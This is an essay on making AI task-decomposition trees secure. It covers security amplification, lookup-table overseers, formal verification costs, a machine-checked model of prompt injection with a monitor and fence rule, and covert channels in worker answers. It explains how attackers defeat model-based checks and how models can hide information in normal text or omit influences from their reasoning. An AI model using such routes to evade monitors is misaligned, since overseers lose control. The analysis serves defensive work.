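Christiano's proposed remedy, security amplification, is to combine workers into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. By an attack, he means a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating. The argument has four premises:

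1. Some queries are too simple to split any further. Call the complexity of these basic queries *k⁰*.
2. The simplest attack on an individual has complexity *kᴬ*, which is greater than *k⁰*.
3. A group can split any query of complexity *kᴬ* or more until every piece is simpler than *kᴬ*.
4. If every member of the group cooperates, so does the group.

Every piece that reaches a member is too simple to be an attack, so nothing as simple as *kᴬ* can be an attack on the group. A group of such groups should be even harder to attack, and repeating this might eventually make every attack infeasible. Premise 4 is a separate problem, because well-behaved members can form a badly behaved group.

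Christiano gave the example of a worker who fails when they read the phrase "not playing solitaire". If three workers each read one of the words and the others handle only pointers, nobody reads the whole phrase. A misleading argument is harder to handle safely, because it may be persuasive as a whole even if each sentence is harmless. Workers would have to judge whether a conclusion follows without reading the full argument. Christiano thought this was plausible but couldn't show that it would work.

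#### Measuring complexity

Premises 2 and 3 need a measure of complexity. Christiano imagined choosing queries at random with a mixture of well-meaning methods, such as picking an event from one's life and asking about it. Let *µ*(*Q*) be the probability of choosing query *Q*. Its complexity, in bits, is:

> *k*(*Q*) = −log₂ *µ*(*Q*)

A query with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits, and rarer queries are more complex.

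Half of the time, the method is to choose a query and then pick one of the subqueries that come up in answering it. This makes a subquery more probable if many different queries lead to it. Suppose *Q₁*, *Q₂* and so on all lead to the subquery *Q′*, and each of them has *N* subqueries. Then:

> *µ*(*Q′*) > (*µ*(*Q₁*) + *µ*(*Q₂*) + …) / 2*N*

If the original query accounts for no more than 1/(2*N*) of the sum in brackets, the right-hand side is at least as large as the original's probability. The subquery is then more probable than the original, and therefore simpler. With 16 subqueries, the limit is 1/32, so the subquery has to omit about five bits of information about where it came from.

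In the trial-report tree, "What do the tables show?" is simple because it could come from almost any report, whereas "Do the tables confirm that the drug cut heart attacks by 30%?" could come from very few. A leading question therefore stays complex and also threatens isolation. Christiano's standard differs from noninterference in allowing a subquery to reveal something about its source.

Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition and expected somebody to find a better one.

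#### How many queries are safe?

Christiano also estimated how complex a query could safely be. One person generating a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 in a year, so ten people would produce 2 million. People actively looking for attacks might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does, so testing the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random queries seemed practical. Christiano felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ queries would contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10³⁰, and didn't know where between them attacks would start to appear. Both numbers are guesses about a careful, well-briefed person, and no experiment supports either.

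10⁸ is about 27 bits and 10³⁰ is about 100 bits. By the definition of complexity, these figures also limit the number of different queries. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 10⁸ queries can have a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more. A worker who receives only queries up to that complexity has a finite list of possible inputs.

### High- and low-bandwidth oversight

William Saunders, an alignment researcher, used this finite list to distinguish two kinds of overseer, the person who splits up tasks in Christiano's scheme. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much material as time allows. Most people probably picture this kind of worker when they imagine a tree. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a finite set. This limit applies to both the original question and the answers to subquestions, and the overseer passes on everything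 else without reading it.

Saunders converted Christiano's two figures into amounts of text:

| Measure | 10⁸ inputs | 10³⁰ inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 27 bits | 100 bits |
| Typical English | 10 words | 38 words |
| Words chosen freely from a list of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |

The figures for typical English assume that each word carries about 2.6 bits, because the surrounding words make it easy to predict. If each word carries five bits, the range falls to 5 to 20 words.

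Numbers use up the allowance even faster. An arbitrary three-digit number carries about 10 bits, so ten of them reach the limit that Christiano considered unsafe. A low-bandwidth worker at node 2 could not read even a small table at once, so separate workers would have to read a few cells each.

#### The worker as a lookup table

Saunders pointed out that if a person can receive only a finite set of inputs, somebody could record the person's response to each one in a lookup table and replace the person with the table. Anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do a task should therefore also doubt that a tree of low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

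With the lookup table, a designer can also apply Anderson's third requirement, "small enough to verify", to a worker. If the table has 10⁸ rows, 500 people could check every row in about a year at Christiano's rate of 200,000 rows per person per year. AI models could do it much faster, but the designer would then have to trust them to recognise a bad row. If the table has 10³⁰ rows, the same 500 people would need about 10²² years.

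A worker outside the TCB doesn't need this treatment, but it could be very useful for the root, which joins the TCB when it reads node 1's answer before writing to node 2. Suppose the interface reduces node 1's answer to "benefit", "no benefit" or "unclear". The table then has a row for each answer, and the designer can check that all three rows send node 2 the same question. A monitor that watches one run can't make this comparison. The component that limits the root's inputs has to be in the TCB, because an input that isn't in the table has no verified response.

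This method fails for contexts of ordinary length. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts of a thousand tokens. Most are nonsense, but even at 2.6 bits a word, there are more than 10⁵⁰⁰ possible thousand-token passages (about 750 words) of ordinary English. Sampling can show that attacks are rare among the contexts that testers try, but not that none exist, and an attacker will search for the exceptions.

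A proof can cover more cases than anyone could list, as the seL4 proofs do. But there is no precise specification of good judgement, so nobody can prove that a person or a large language model meets it.

### Objections to low-bandwidth oversight

Wei Dai, who debated the scheme with Christiano at length, objected that some skills can't be divided into small tasks. A translator learns from whole sentences and can use that knowledge only by reading a whole sentence. If each worker sees only a word or two, most of that skill is lost.

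Christiano accepted that, after enough splitting, the system might not know French at all and might have to recommend a dictionary. He hoped that large numbers of workers who could answer only the billion most common queries could still build arbitrarily capable systems, which could then learn skills such as translation from outside sources. He argued that even recognising a picture could be split up. In a game he tried three times, two players disagreed about what an image showed and supported their claims with simpler ones, such as "it has pointy ears", until the judge needed to look at only one pixel. He thought an honest player could win quite easily.

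Dai replied that this works only when people can explain how they tell things apart. Most people can distinguish two similar faces without being able to say how they differ. Dai thought the same problem affected skills the tree needs, such as noticing that a request is ambiguous or working out what a user would object to. Learning these skills from outside experts brings back the original dilemma, because large pieces of text could mislead the experts and small pieces would not draw out what they know. Christiano answered that a misunderstanding is a failure of competence, which further amplification might correct, and that the priority is to prevent workers from acting against the user. This answers a narrower question than the one Dai raised, since an assistant that constantly misunderstands people is of little use even if it is trying to help.

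One researcher also thought it unlikely that such a system could compete with others, and preferred to let workers read more while filtering out strange inputs. According to Dai, Christiano was about evenly divided between high- and low-bandwidth oversight. Isolation alone need not limit the system so much. The designer can restrict the root to a short list of inputs and let nodes 1, 2 and 3 read as much as they need, because those nodes are already outside the TCB.

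Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, made a broader objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He could not find a consistent way to set all the scheme's variables so that the whole scheme worked, and he suspected that addressing one difficulty made others worse. Bandwidth is an example, because widening a worker's inputs restores lost skills but makes the worker impossible to check. Nobody has shown that any setting makes a worker both skilled enough and checkable enough.

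Low-bandwidth oversight also requires someone to know how to split tasks safely before the system starts. High-bandwidth workers can use common sense as they go, but a lookup table contains only what its builders put there. Saunders said people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would then learn that reasoning. Dai suggested having a high-bandwidth tree design the low-bandwidth worker. Another participant objected that a corrupted tree could produce a design that corrupts the people who check it. A defender of the idea replied that a tree of 10¹⁵ workers might be large enough to produce a good design but small enough to avoid attack, while one of 10²⁰ would be too large to avoid it.

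Saunders also described a more practical version, in which a research team writes a manual and hires workers to follow it. The manual replaces a table that would be too long to write out, much as training lets a translator handle more sentences than anybody could list. The team also studies how workers apply the manual and monitors the quality of their work. A worker who follows the manual closely needs less independent judgement, so the system's safety depends more on the people who wrote it. These people are trusted operators because they write the tree's policy, even if they never answer a question in it.

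## Verifying the trusted part

Anderson's third requirement is that the mechanism be small enough for somebody to analyse completely, so the limit depends on how much work the analysis takes, not on a fixed number of lines. In the trial-report tree, the code that joins node 2's question to the tables might fit on one page. But that code runs inside a larger program, on an operating system, and a fault in either could give node 2 the abstract. Verifying the code is therefore of limited use unless somebody has also verified the program and the operating system.

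### What seL4 cost

Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives figures for the seL4 kernel in 2009, when the team finished the correctness proof. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line it covered. Design, documentation, programming and verification together took about 25 person-years.

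Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, broke the effort down and added the later proofs:

| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Designing and programming the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 person-years |
| Specifications and correctness proof | 11.5 person-years |
| Integrity proof | 7.4 person-months |
| Confidentiality proof | 40.7 person-months |
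| Proof that the machine code matches the C code | 2 person-years |

The integrity figure comes from a week-by-week count of everyone's time, which replaced a higher estimate. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving integrity directly on the C code, instead of on the specification, would have taken about ten times as long. Confidentiality needed more work mainly because they first had to remove the specification's open choices and repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 of the 40.7 months.

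Verification found 144 bugs in the C code, in addition to the 16 that tests and student projects had already uncovered. Most were slips, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification. For example, the code checked for the wrong value when no interrupt was waiting.

Changes to verified code can also take a lot of work. Klein and colleagues added a system call that bundles several existing ones, which took a day to design and write and about a week to verify. Interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several months to add and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. Agent software changes constantly, so a tree's designer should keep the assembler separate from the framework around it. Otherwise, each new feature in the framework could require a new proof.

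### From a kernel to an agent runtime

Klein and colleagues expected that verifying a similar kernel with the same methods would take about six person-years, since the tools now exist. That is 0.8 person-years per thousand lines of C. The table applies this rate to other code discussed so far.

| Code | Approximate lines | Person-years at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Router manager in the secure access controller | 1,500 | 1.2 |
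| seL4's verified C code in 2009 | 7,500 | 6 |
| Firmware that AgenTEE has to trust | 27,000 | 22 |
| Hypervisor that AgenTEE avoids trusting | 300,000 | 240 |
| Linux kernel | Millions | 800 for each million |

The larger estimates are probably too low, because verification effort can grow faster than the code. When the seL4 team added page tables, it had to show that every operation in the kernel preserved the new properties, including operations unrelated to page tables.

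The size of an agent runtime's own code can also be misleading, because everything that shares its memory may be able to alter it. *AgentKernel*, which proposes an operating system for agents, compares several existing runtimes on this point. AIOS has a component called a kernel, but agents submitted to it run in the same Python process and can bypass its system calls. SmythOS is a library that runs inside the host application, where any code that reaches the underlying storage connection can skip the access checks. Letta runs as a separate server, but by default it runs tools without isolating them.

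If the assembler for node 2 ran in such a process, the TCB would include every library and agent loaded there, even if the assembler itself were short. The designer can avoid this by giving the assembler its own process or virtual machine. The main thing to verify is then the operating system or hypervisor.

### Proofs written by AI

At the 2009 rate, most projects could not practically verify anything much larger than seL4. Language models have changed this, and they can write proofs without becoming part of the TCB. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. The designer has to trust the checker, but it is a small program.

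Researchers have applied this approach to systems code:

- **seL4:** *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, presented at the OSDI conference in 2026, combines fine-tuned language models with conventional proof tools, which repair rejected steps and finish off simple goals. It proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from the seL4 proofs.
- **Open-source libraries:** Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total length, which is about 900 times that of the 2009 seL4 proof.
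- **Signal:** Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved that the messaging app's main library keeps several of its protocol's security promises. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the machine code.
- **A whole Linux program:** Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a proof covering everything a Linux process does while running one compiled program, including the standard C library. Frontier models wrote it with guidance from experts.

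The seL4 benchmark is an easier test than a new verification project, because people had already chosen the theorems and the order in which to prove them. That preparation can take years. Proofcraft finished the correctness proof for 64-bit Arm in April 2024 but did not complete the two security proofs until August 2026, although both already existed for other processors.

The closest example to a decomposition tree is the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the toolkit's code into formal models, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the order of events). Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcomed the result but noted that a run like this can find bugs without showing that the code is correct.

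### What cheaper proof does not supply

Verifying software takes more than a proof checker because theorems about software can be much harder to state than those of mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and anyone who knows some algebra can read it and agree that it is the right statement. But the proofs about Signal rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor descriptions, more than three times the length of the C code that the seL4 team verified in 2009. An error in the trusted lines could make a valid proof worthless.

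Chaudhuri and colleagues had a human-guided agent write the specifications, while the agents that wrote the proofs worked without supervision. This division is sensible because a checker can catch a bad proof but not a bad specification. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

The assembler for node 2 shows how easily a specification can go wrong. Let *q* be the question, *t* the tables and *a* the abstract. The designer might require that, for all values of these:

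> assemble(*q*, *t*, *a*) = assemble(*q*, *t*, *a′*)

This rules out any influence from the abstract. But an assembler that always returns a blank page also meets it. The designer could instead require:

> assemble(*q*, *t*, *a*) = *q* followed by *t*

This version implies the first and also requires the assembler to deliver the right text. A person can check it at a glance, which now matters more than the length of the proof. An assembler that has to choose the relevant tables would need a specification of relevance, and nobody has a short one.

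The one-line specification still covers only the assembler, which will deliver a leading question unchanged. In a keynote at the seL4 Summit (2026), Anjana Rajan described the general problem that every component may behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable.

When proofs take less effort, people can prove things they would otherwise have to assume. For example, proofs about machine code remove the need to trust a compiler. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, are building a framework for verifying xv6, a small operating system, with the help of AI agents. Their model of the computer includes page tables, interrupts, power failures and DMA, which the seL4 proofs leave to an assumption. However, no proof can show that a real chip matches the model, so somebody has to test that separately.

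### Machine-checked results on prompt injection

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* applies AI-written proofs to agents. Claude Code helped write about 31,600 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which checked every proof. The result is about a mathematical model of an agent, not a running program.

The model contains a fixed plan, a language model that may obey planted instructions, and a monitor that allows or refuses each tool call. The paper compares this agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys planted text. Let *σ₁* and *σ₂* be two possible values of the user's private data. The agent is "relatively secure" if, for every such pair:

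> If an attacker can tell *σ₁* from *σ₂* through the agent, then an attacker can also tell them apart through the reference agent.

Suppose an agent sends its owner's calendar to anybody who asks for a meeting. An attacker who plants an instruction to send the calendar learns nothing extra, because they could have got it by asking for a meeting. If the instruction also gets the attacker a password reset code, the agent fails the test. The agent violates noninterference even without a planted instruction, because a stranger's email leads it to disclose private data.

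The main result, the "fence" theorem, covers the rule described earlier, under which the agent's first untrusted read permanently removes every tool that a planted instruction could call. The agent is then relatively secure whatever its plan. The proof assumes that each planted instruction causes a single tool call, and that private data and the monitor's replies don't affect when the model obeys a planted instruction. A fence after the first untrusted read is too late, because the model may act on a planted instruction before the fence takes effect.

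The standard can pass an agent that leaks a secret. Suppose the reference agent lets anyone guess a secret and says whether the guess is right, while planted text makes the real agent send the whole secret. The real agent still passes, because an attacker could already tell any two secrets apart by guessing one of them to the reference agent. The paper therefore defines a stricter version that rules this out, and the fence meets it.

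The framework also gives verdicts on 25 small example agents, two of which are relevant to a tree's operators. If an operator approves the use of a "send" tool, a planted instruction can use that approval to send something else first. If the operator approves the exact message, only that message can be sent, but its timing may reveal whether the message matches some private data.

#### Matching the conditions to the tree

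The theorems apply only to a runtime that meets seven conditions. The table matches each condition to the parts of a tree that would have to meet it.

| Condition | What it requires | Part of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter runs the plan, and the model can't skip or change a step | Router |
| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, which takes one request at a time | Tools and their permission checks |
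| Mediated reads | Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor allows it | Context assembler |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted text | Inference server and memory store |
| Trusted channels | An attacker can't write to the sources of trusted input | Human operators and memory store |
| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see | Router and tools, including their error messages |
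| Limited observation | The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Inference server, logs and screens |

Several of these conditions are hard to meet in a tree. A tree that runs nodes in parallel has to put their requests in some order before they reach the monitor. A memory store that brings old notes into a new session breaks the fresh-session condition, and a human worker can't meet it. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers is not a trusted channel, and neither is a notebook that every node can edit.

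Checking these conditions requires separately verifying the runtime's code. Even then, the theorems cover only a single agent with a plan fixed in advance, so they don't apply to systems of several agents. The designer also can't assume that combining secure parts produces a secure system. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that can only read email is secure, and so is one that can only fetch web pages, but an agent that can do both leaks data.

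### When a check is itself a model

Fixed code can't judge whether a question is leading or whether an email contains an instruction, so many designers give that job to a language model. If a guarantee depends on the model's verdict, the model is in the trusted computing base.

*AgentKernel* has two such checks. One decides whether incoming text that has passed a rule-based filter is an attempt to manipulate the agent. The other decides, when fixed rules can't, whether a proposed action fits the user's goal. The paper's formal list of trusted components omits both, but its discussion of limitations includes them in the TCB. The paper also calls the TCB large and leaves formal verification to later work.

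Each list can be right for a different guarantee. *AgentKernel* works out which files and network addresses a tool may use, and the Linux kernel then enforces those limits. A mistaken classifier can't let a tool exceed its limits, so the classifiers are outside the TCB for the guarantee that tools stay within them, but inside it for any guarantee that the limits are appropriate.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) calls a TCB that relies on a language model "probabilistic" and compares it to a processor whose memory protection works only most of the time. If a monitor is right 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases it gets wrong, and nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. The paper suggests that building provable defences on such a base may be impossible.

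The arithmetic is discouraging even without an attacker. If a check makes an error with probability *e* at each step, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting through *n* steps without one is:

> (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each step has a 1% error rate, the chance of 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A tree with 10,000 workers, like the one Ought imagined, would need an error rate of 1 in 10,000 to have the same chance.

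Real errors are often not independent. Suppose that for 1% of reports the check fails on every question, and for the rest it never fails. A tree that asks 100 questions about one report has a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 100 errors. The average is still one error per tree, but someone who tests a few ordinary reports will probably see no failures.

The check is less reliable against an attacker, who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 99% chance in 459. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that attackers can also use search and optimisation, instead of guessing, to find text that looks harmless but gets past the model. If the check always gives the same answer to the same text, an attacker who finds one wording that works can use it every time. *On the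 Relative Security of Prompt Injection* cites experiments in which adaptive attacks defeated 12 recent defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

#### What layers can support

The usual reply is that no single check has to be perfect. In *AgentKernel*, for example, planted text would have to get past the input filters, avoid the labels on stored memories or work despite them, and then cause an action that the limits on tools allow. If two independent checks each miss 1% of attacks, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both, and the chance of 100 steps without an error rises from 37% with one check to 99% with both.

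This is a good reason to add layers, but the calculation depends on independence. The correct formula is:

> Pr(both miss) = Pr(the first misses) × Pr(the second misses, given that the first did)

If both checks use similar models, text that fools one may usually fool the other. The last term could then be close to 1, and the second check would add almost nothing. *AgentKernel* does not claim that its layers fail independently, because they share labels and a mistake in an early layer can cause errors in a later one. Its limits on files and network access are a better second layer than another classifier, because the Linux kernel enforces them no matter how the text is worded.

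Layers of model-based checks can support a statistical claim about inputs like those tested. If a check makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar inputs is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trials without an error. An attacker chooses inputs differently from the tester, so this bound may not apply to an attack. A theorem such as those for PerMIT or seL4 applies however the inputs are chosen, as long as its assumptions hold.

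For node 2, a model that checks for leading questions can make leaks less common, but a root that has read node 1's answer stays in the TCB. If the root writes node 2's question before reading that answer, the designer can add the same check without having to trust the check for isolation. The check reads only the question and perhaps the tables, so its decisions have the same distribution for every abstract. Letting the check read the abstract might help it recognise the claim, but its refusals could then depend on the abstract, so it would have to join the TCB.

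## What isolation leaves to the model's good behaviour

Suppose every trusted part of the trial-report tree works correctly. Node 2 receives its question and the tables, and nothing it reads depends on the abstract. But it misreads a 3% reduction as 30%, and node 3 approves a misleading abstract. The tree has given the wrong answer even though the isolation guarantee held.

The tree still depends on workers giving true answers, on whoever writes the questions asking sensible ones, and on each permitted message carrying only what it appears to carry. If node 2 reports "The main outcome fell by 3%", the isolation mechanism can't show whether the wording also encodes something else from the tables.

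### How much a permitted answer can carry

The limit of log₂ *n* bits on a choice among *n* options applies to answers as well as questions. If fixed code accepts only "yes" or "no" from node 2, the answer carries at most one bit. If node 2 may write 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is:

> log₂(100,000²⁰⁰) = 200 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 3,300 bits

Most of those sequences are gibberish, so an answer that has to pass for normal English can carry less information. At 2.6 bits a word, the estimate Saunders used for human overseers, 200 tokens (about 150 words) can carry roughly 390 bits, which is still enough for three 128-bit encryption keys.

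Small additions to the format raise the limit on how much information node 2 can send. If it can decline to answer as well as answer yes or no, each reply can carry about 1.6 bits. The answers to a hundred yes-or-no questions can carry 100 bits in total, and the time node 2 takes to reply can carry more unless the router hides it.

Language models can hide information in ordinary-looking text, so reading an answer doesn't reveal how much of this capacity a worker has used.

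Code enforces a cap on capacity whatever the worker does. But the cap does not make the worker's answers accurate, because a false "yes" fits into one bit as easily as a true one.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Even if the system blocks all unauthorised access, the program can harm the customer by leaking the data to the program's owner or by doing its job badly.

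Lampson was fairly hopeful that leaks could be controlled. For example, a program could encode data in the bill, which the owner has to receive. Restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. The customer can remove the leak by calculating the bill from the owner's published prices, so that the program cannot affect the amount. Lampson called this "masking", and suggested that a customer who could tolerate a small leak might save money by only limiting the capacity of covert channels.

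A designer can mask some features of node 2's answer by fixing its length, format and time of delivery. The content can't be fixed in advance, because node 2 is there to supply an answer the rest of the tree doesn't have.

Lampson saw no general technical solution "short of program certification" for a program that does its job badly. Certifying node 2 would mean proving that it reads tables correctly, which nobody can do for a large model. Lampson noted that a dissatisfied customer at least has the incorrect output as evidence. The user of a tree may lack that evidence, because recognising the mistake could require reading the tables.

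### What separate contexts did for an early model

Separate contexts might still make a model behave better on average. In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether they make its written reasoning more faithful, meaning that the reasoning reflects what actually determined the answer. They used a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions, and compared three ways of prompting it:

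- **Chain of thought:** the model reasons step by step and then answers.
- **Chain-of-thought decomposition:** the model writes subquestions and answers them, all in one context.
- **Factored decomposition:** the model answers each subquestion in a new context.

Two of the tests altered the model's reasoning and checked whether its final answer changed. One cut the reasoning short, and the other inserted a mistake and had the model continue from there. A model that relies on its written reasoning should change its answer more often than one that doesn't.

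The other two tests introduced a bias, one by having the user suggest a wrong answer and the other by making A the correct choice in every worked example. The model's reasoning never mentioned either bias, so a fall in accuracy meant something outside the stated reasoning had affected the answer.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
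| Accuracy without a bias | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy when every example has answer A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

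Separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points on ordinary questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, factored decomposition, which uses separate contexts, scored 72.6%, compared with 64.7% for chain of thought. Splitting the question within a single context made the model more vulnerable to the suggestion, so the separation seems to have mattered more than the subquestions. The last test showed little difference between the methods.

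Factored decomposition still lost nine points because of the user's suggestion. The model could read it when writing the subquestions and when choosing the final answer, much like a root that has seen the abstract. The model also sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, then repeated them without fixing the problem.

The result for inserted mistakes also has a drawback. A final answer that depends more heavily on the subanswers is easier to audit, but one bad subanswer is also more likely to make it wrong.

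### What newer models show

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) tried factored decomposition on Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. Their questions described two people who differed in an attribute such as age or race, and asked something the text didn't reveal. They measured the correlation between how much each detail affected the answer and how often the explanation credited it.

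Factored decomposition raised this correlation from 0.78 to 0.83 for the smaller Qwen model, from 0.73 to 0.78 for the larger one, and from 0.62 to 0.72 for Gemma. The uncertainty ranges overlapped widely, so the true effect could be close to zero. For the larger Qwen model, decomposition didn't reduce the number of influential details that the explanations left out. Luo and colleagues point out that the model still reads the full question when it chooses the subquestions.

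Their own method applies isolation to the question itself. A second model deletes every detail that the first explanation did not credit, and the main model then answers the shortened question in a new context. On questions with a planted hint, this raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for the smaller Qwen model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. A deleted detail can't influence the final answer, but the second model has to delete the right ones, so it belongs in the TCB for any guarantee about what the main model reads.

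Models that reason at length before answering also fail to mention some of what influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a hint in 74.8% of the answers the hint had influenced. An earlier study found 39%, perhaps partly because its hints were less explicit.

The loss of accuracy in the 2023 study may not occur on every task. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) took difficult science questions that models had answered correctly in all three attempts and put several into one prompt. With ten questions in the prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about seven points. Separate contexts would avoid this loss. But those questions were unrelated, whereas a subquestion often makes sense only alongside the others.

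#### Bad briefs and lost findings

Delegation can also fail because a worker misunderstands its question. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) analyses 1,012 records from multi-agent systems and suggests that about one brief in sixteen goes off-target. At that rate, if failures are independent, a tree with three briefs has a 17% chance of at least one going wrong. The estimate is rough because it relies mainly on two of the five systems in the sample.

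Findings can also disappear as agents summarise them. In 550 cases where a search returned one result, the agent's next message used or mentioned it only 57% of the time. The paper treats this as the share of findings that survives each layer of a tree. That estimate may be too low, because an agent is right to ignore an irrelevant result.

The same paper gives a reason to use a tree anyway. The root's context lasts for the whole task, so errors that enter it stay there. An error in a short-lived sub-agent's context disappears with that context, unless the sub-agent's answer passes it on.

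### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell whether its conclusion was true. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims, supporting each with short quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined the case.

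The judges hadn't read the review. Some saw a subclaim and its quotes and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones, for an accuracy of 69%.

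Those figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. Judges disagreed so much that the choice of rules greatly affected the results. Another reasonable rule gave an accuracy of 59%, little better than guessing.

Many errors arose because the judges couldn't see the whole review. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Other parts of the review made clear that they were adults, but no short quote was enough to establish this. The second expert knew the claim was false but couldn't show it, because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals.

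Judges also overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that Ought examined closely. In one argument, the subclaims established that a reviewer was glad a film was spreading despite a ban in China. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad its *political message* was spreading, which nothing in the review supported.

True claims also failed. A review can take a whole paragraph to make a film sound good without stating it in any one sentence, and a small tree of quotes may not convey that. Ought expected larger trees and written rebuttals to help, but this experiment tested neither.

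Perfect isolation would not have prevented these mistakes, but showing each judge more of the review might have prevented some. Node 3 could make the same kind of error on the trial report if it is not shown a footnote that changes the meaning of a result.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had much more success with smaller steps. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

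Each model call receives the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position. Several calls answer the same question independently, and MAKER accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other.

Let *p* be the chance that one vote is correct. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same alternative. If *p* is above one half, the chance that the correct answer wins is:

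> Pr(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

For *s* steps with independent errors, the chance of getting them all right is:

> Pr(all correct) = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

Suppose each vote is right 99.9% of the time. If an answer needs a lead of only one vote to win, the first answer always wins, and the chance of getting all of a million moves right is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises that chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain feasible.

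MAKER made every move correctly using a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and a required lead of three votes. The task was unusually suitable because each step had one right answer and the prompt already contained the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program could also have solved the puzzle, but their aim was to test whether models could carry out a long plan. In a preliminary experiment, models also voted on how to split up multiplication problems. They solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

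#### When workers make the same mistake

The formula assumes that every step is about equally hard and that a wrong vote on a step doesn't make the next vote on it more likely to be wrong. Suppose that one move in the million confuses the model, so that only 40% of its votes are correct. With a lead of three votes, the chance of getting that move right is 23%, so the chance of getting the whole solution right is at most 23%. Raising the lead to ten reduces the chance of getting the move right to under 2%, because voting favours the answer the model gives most often.

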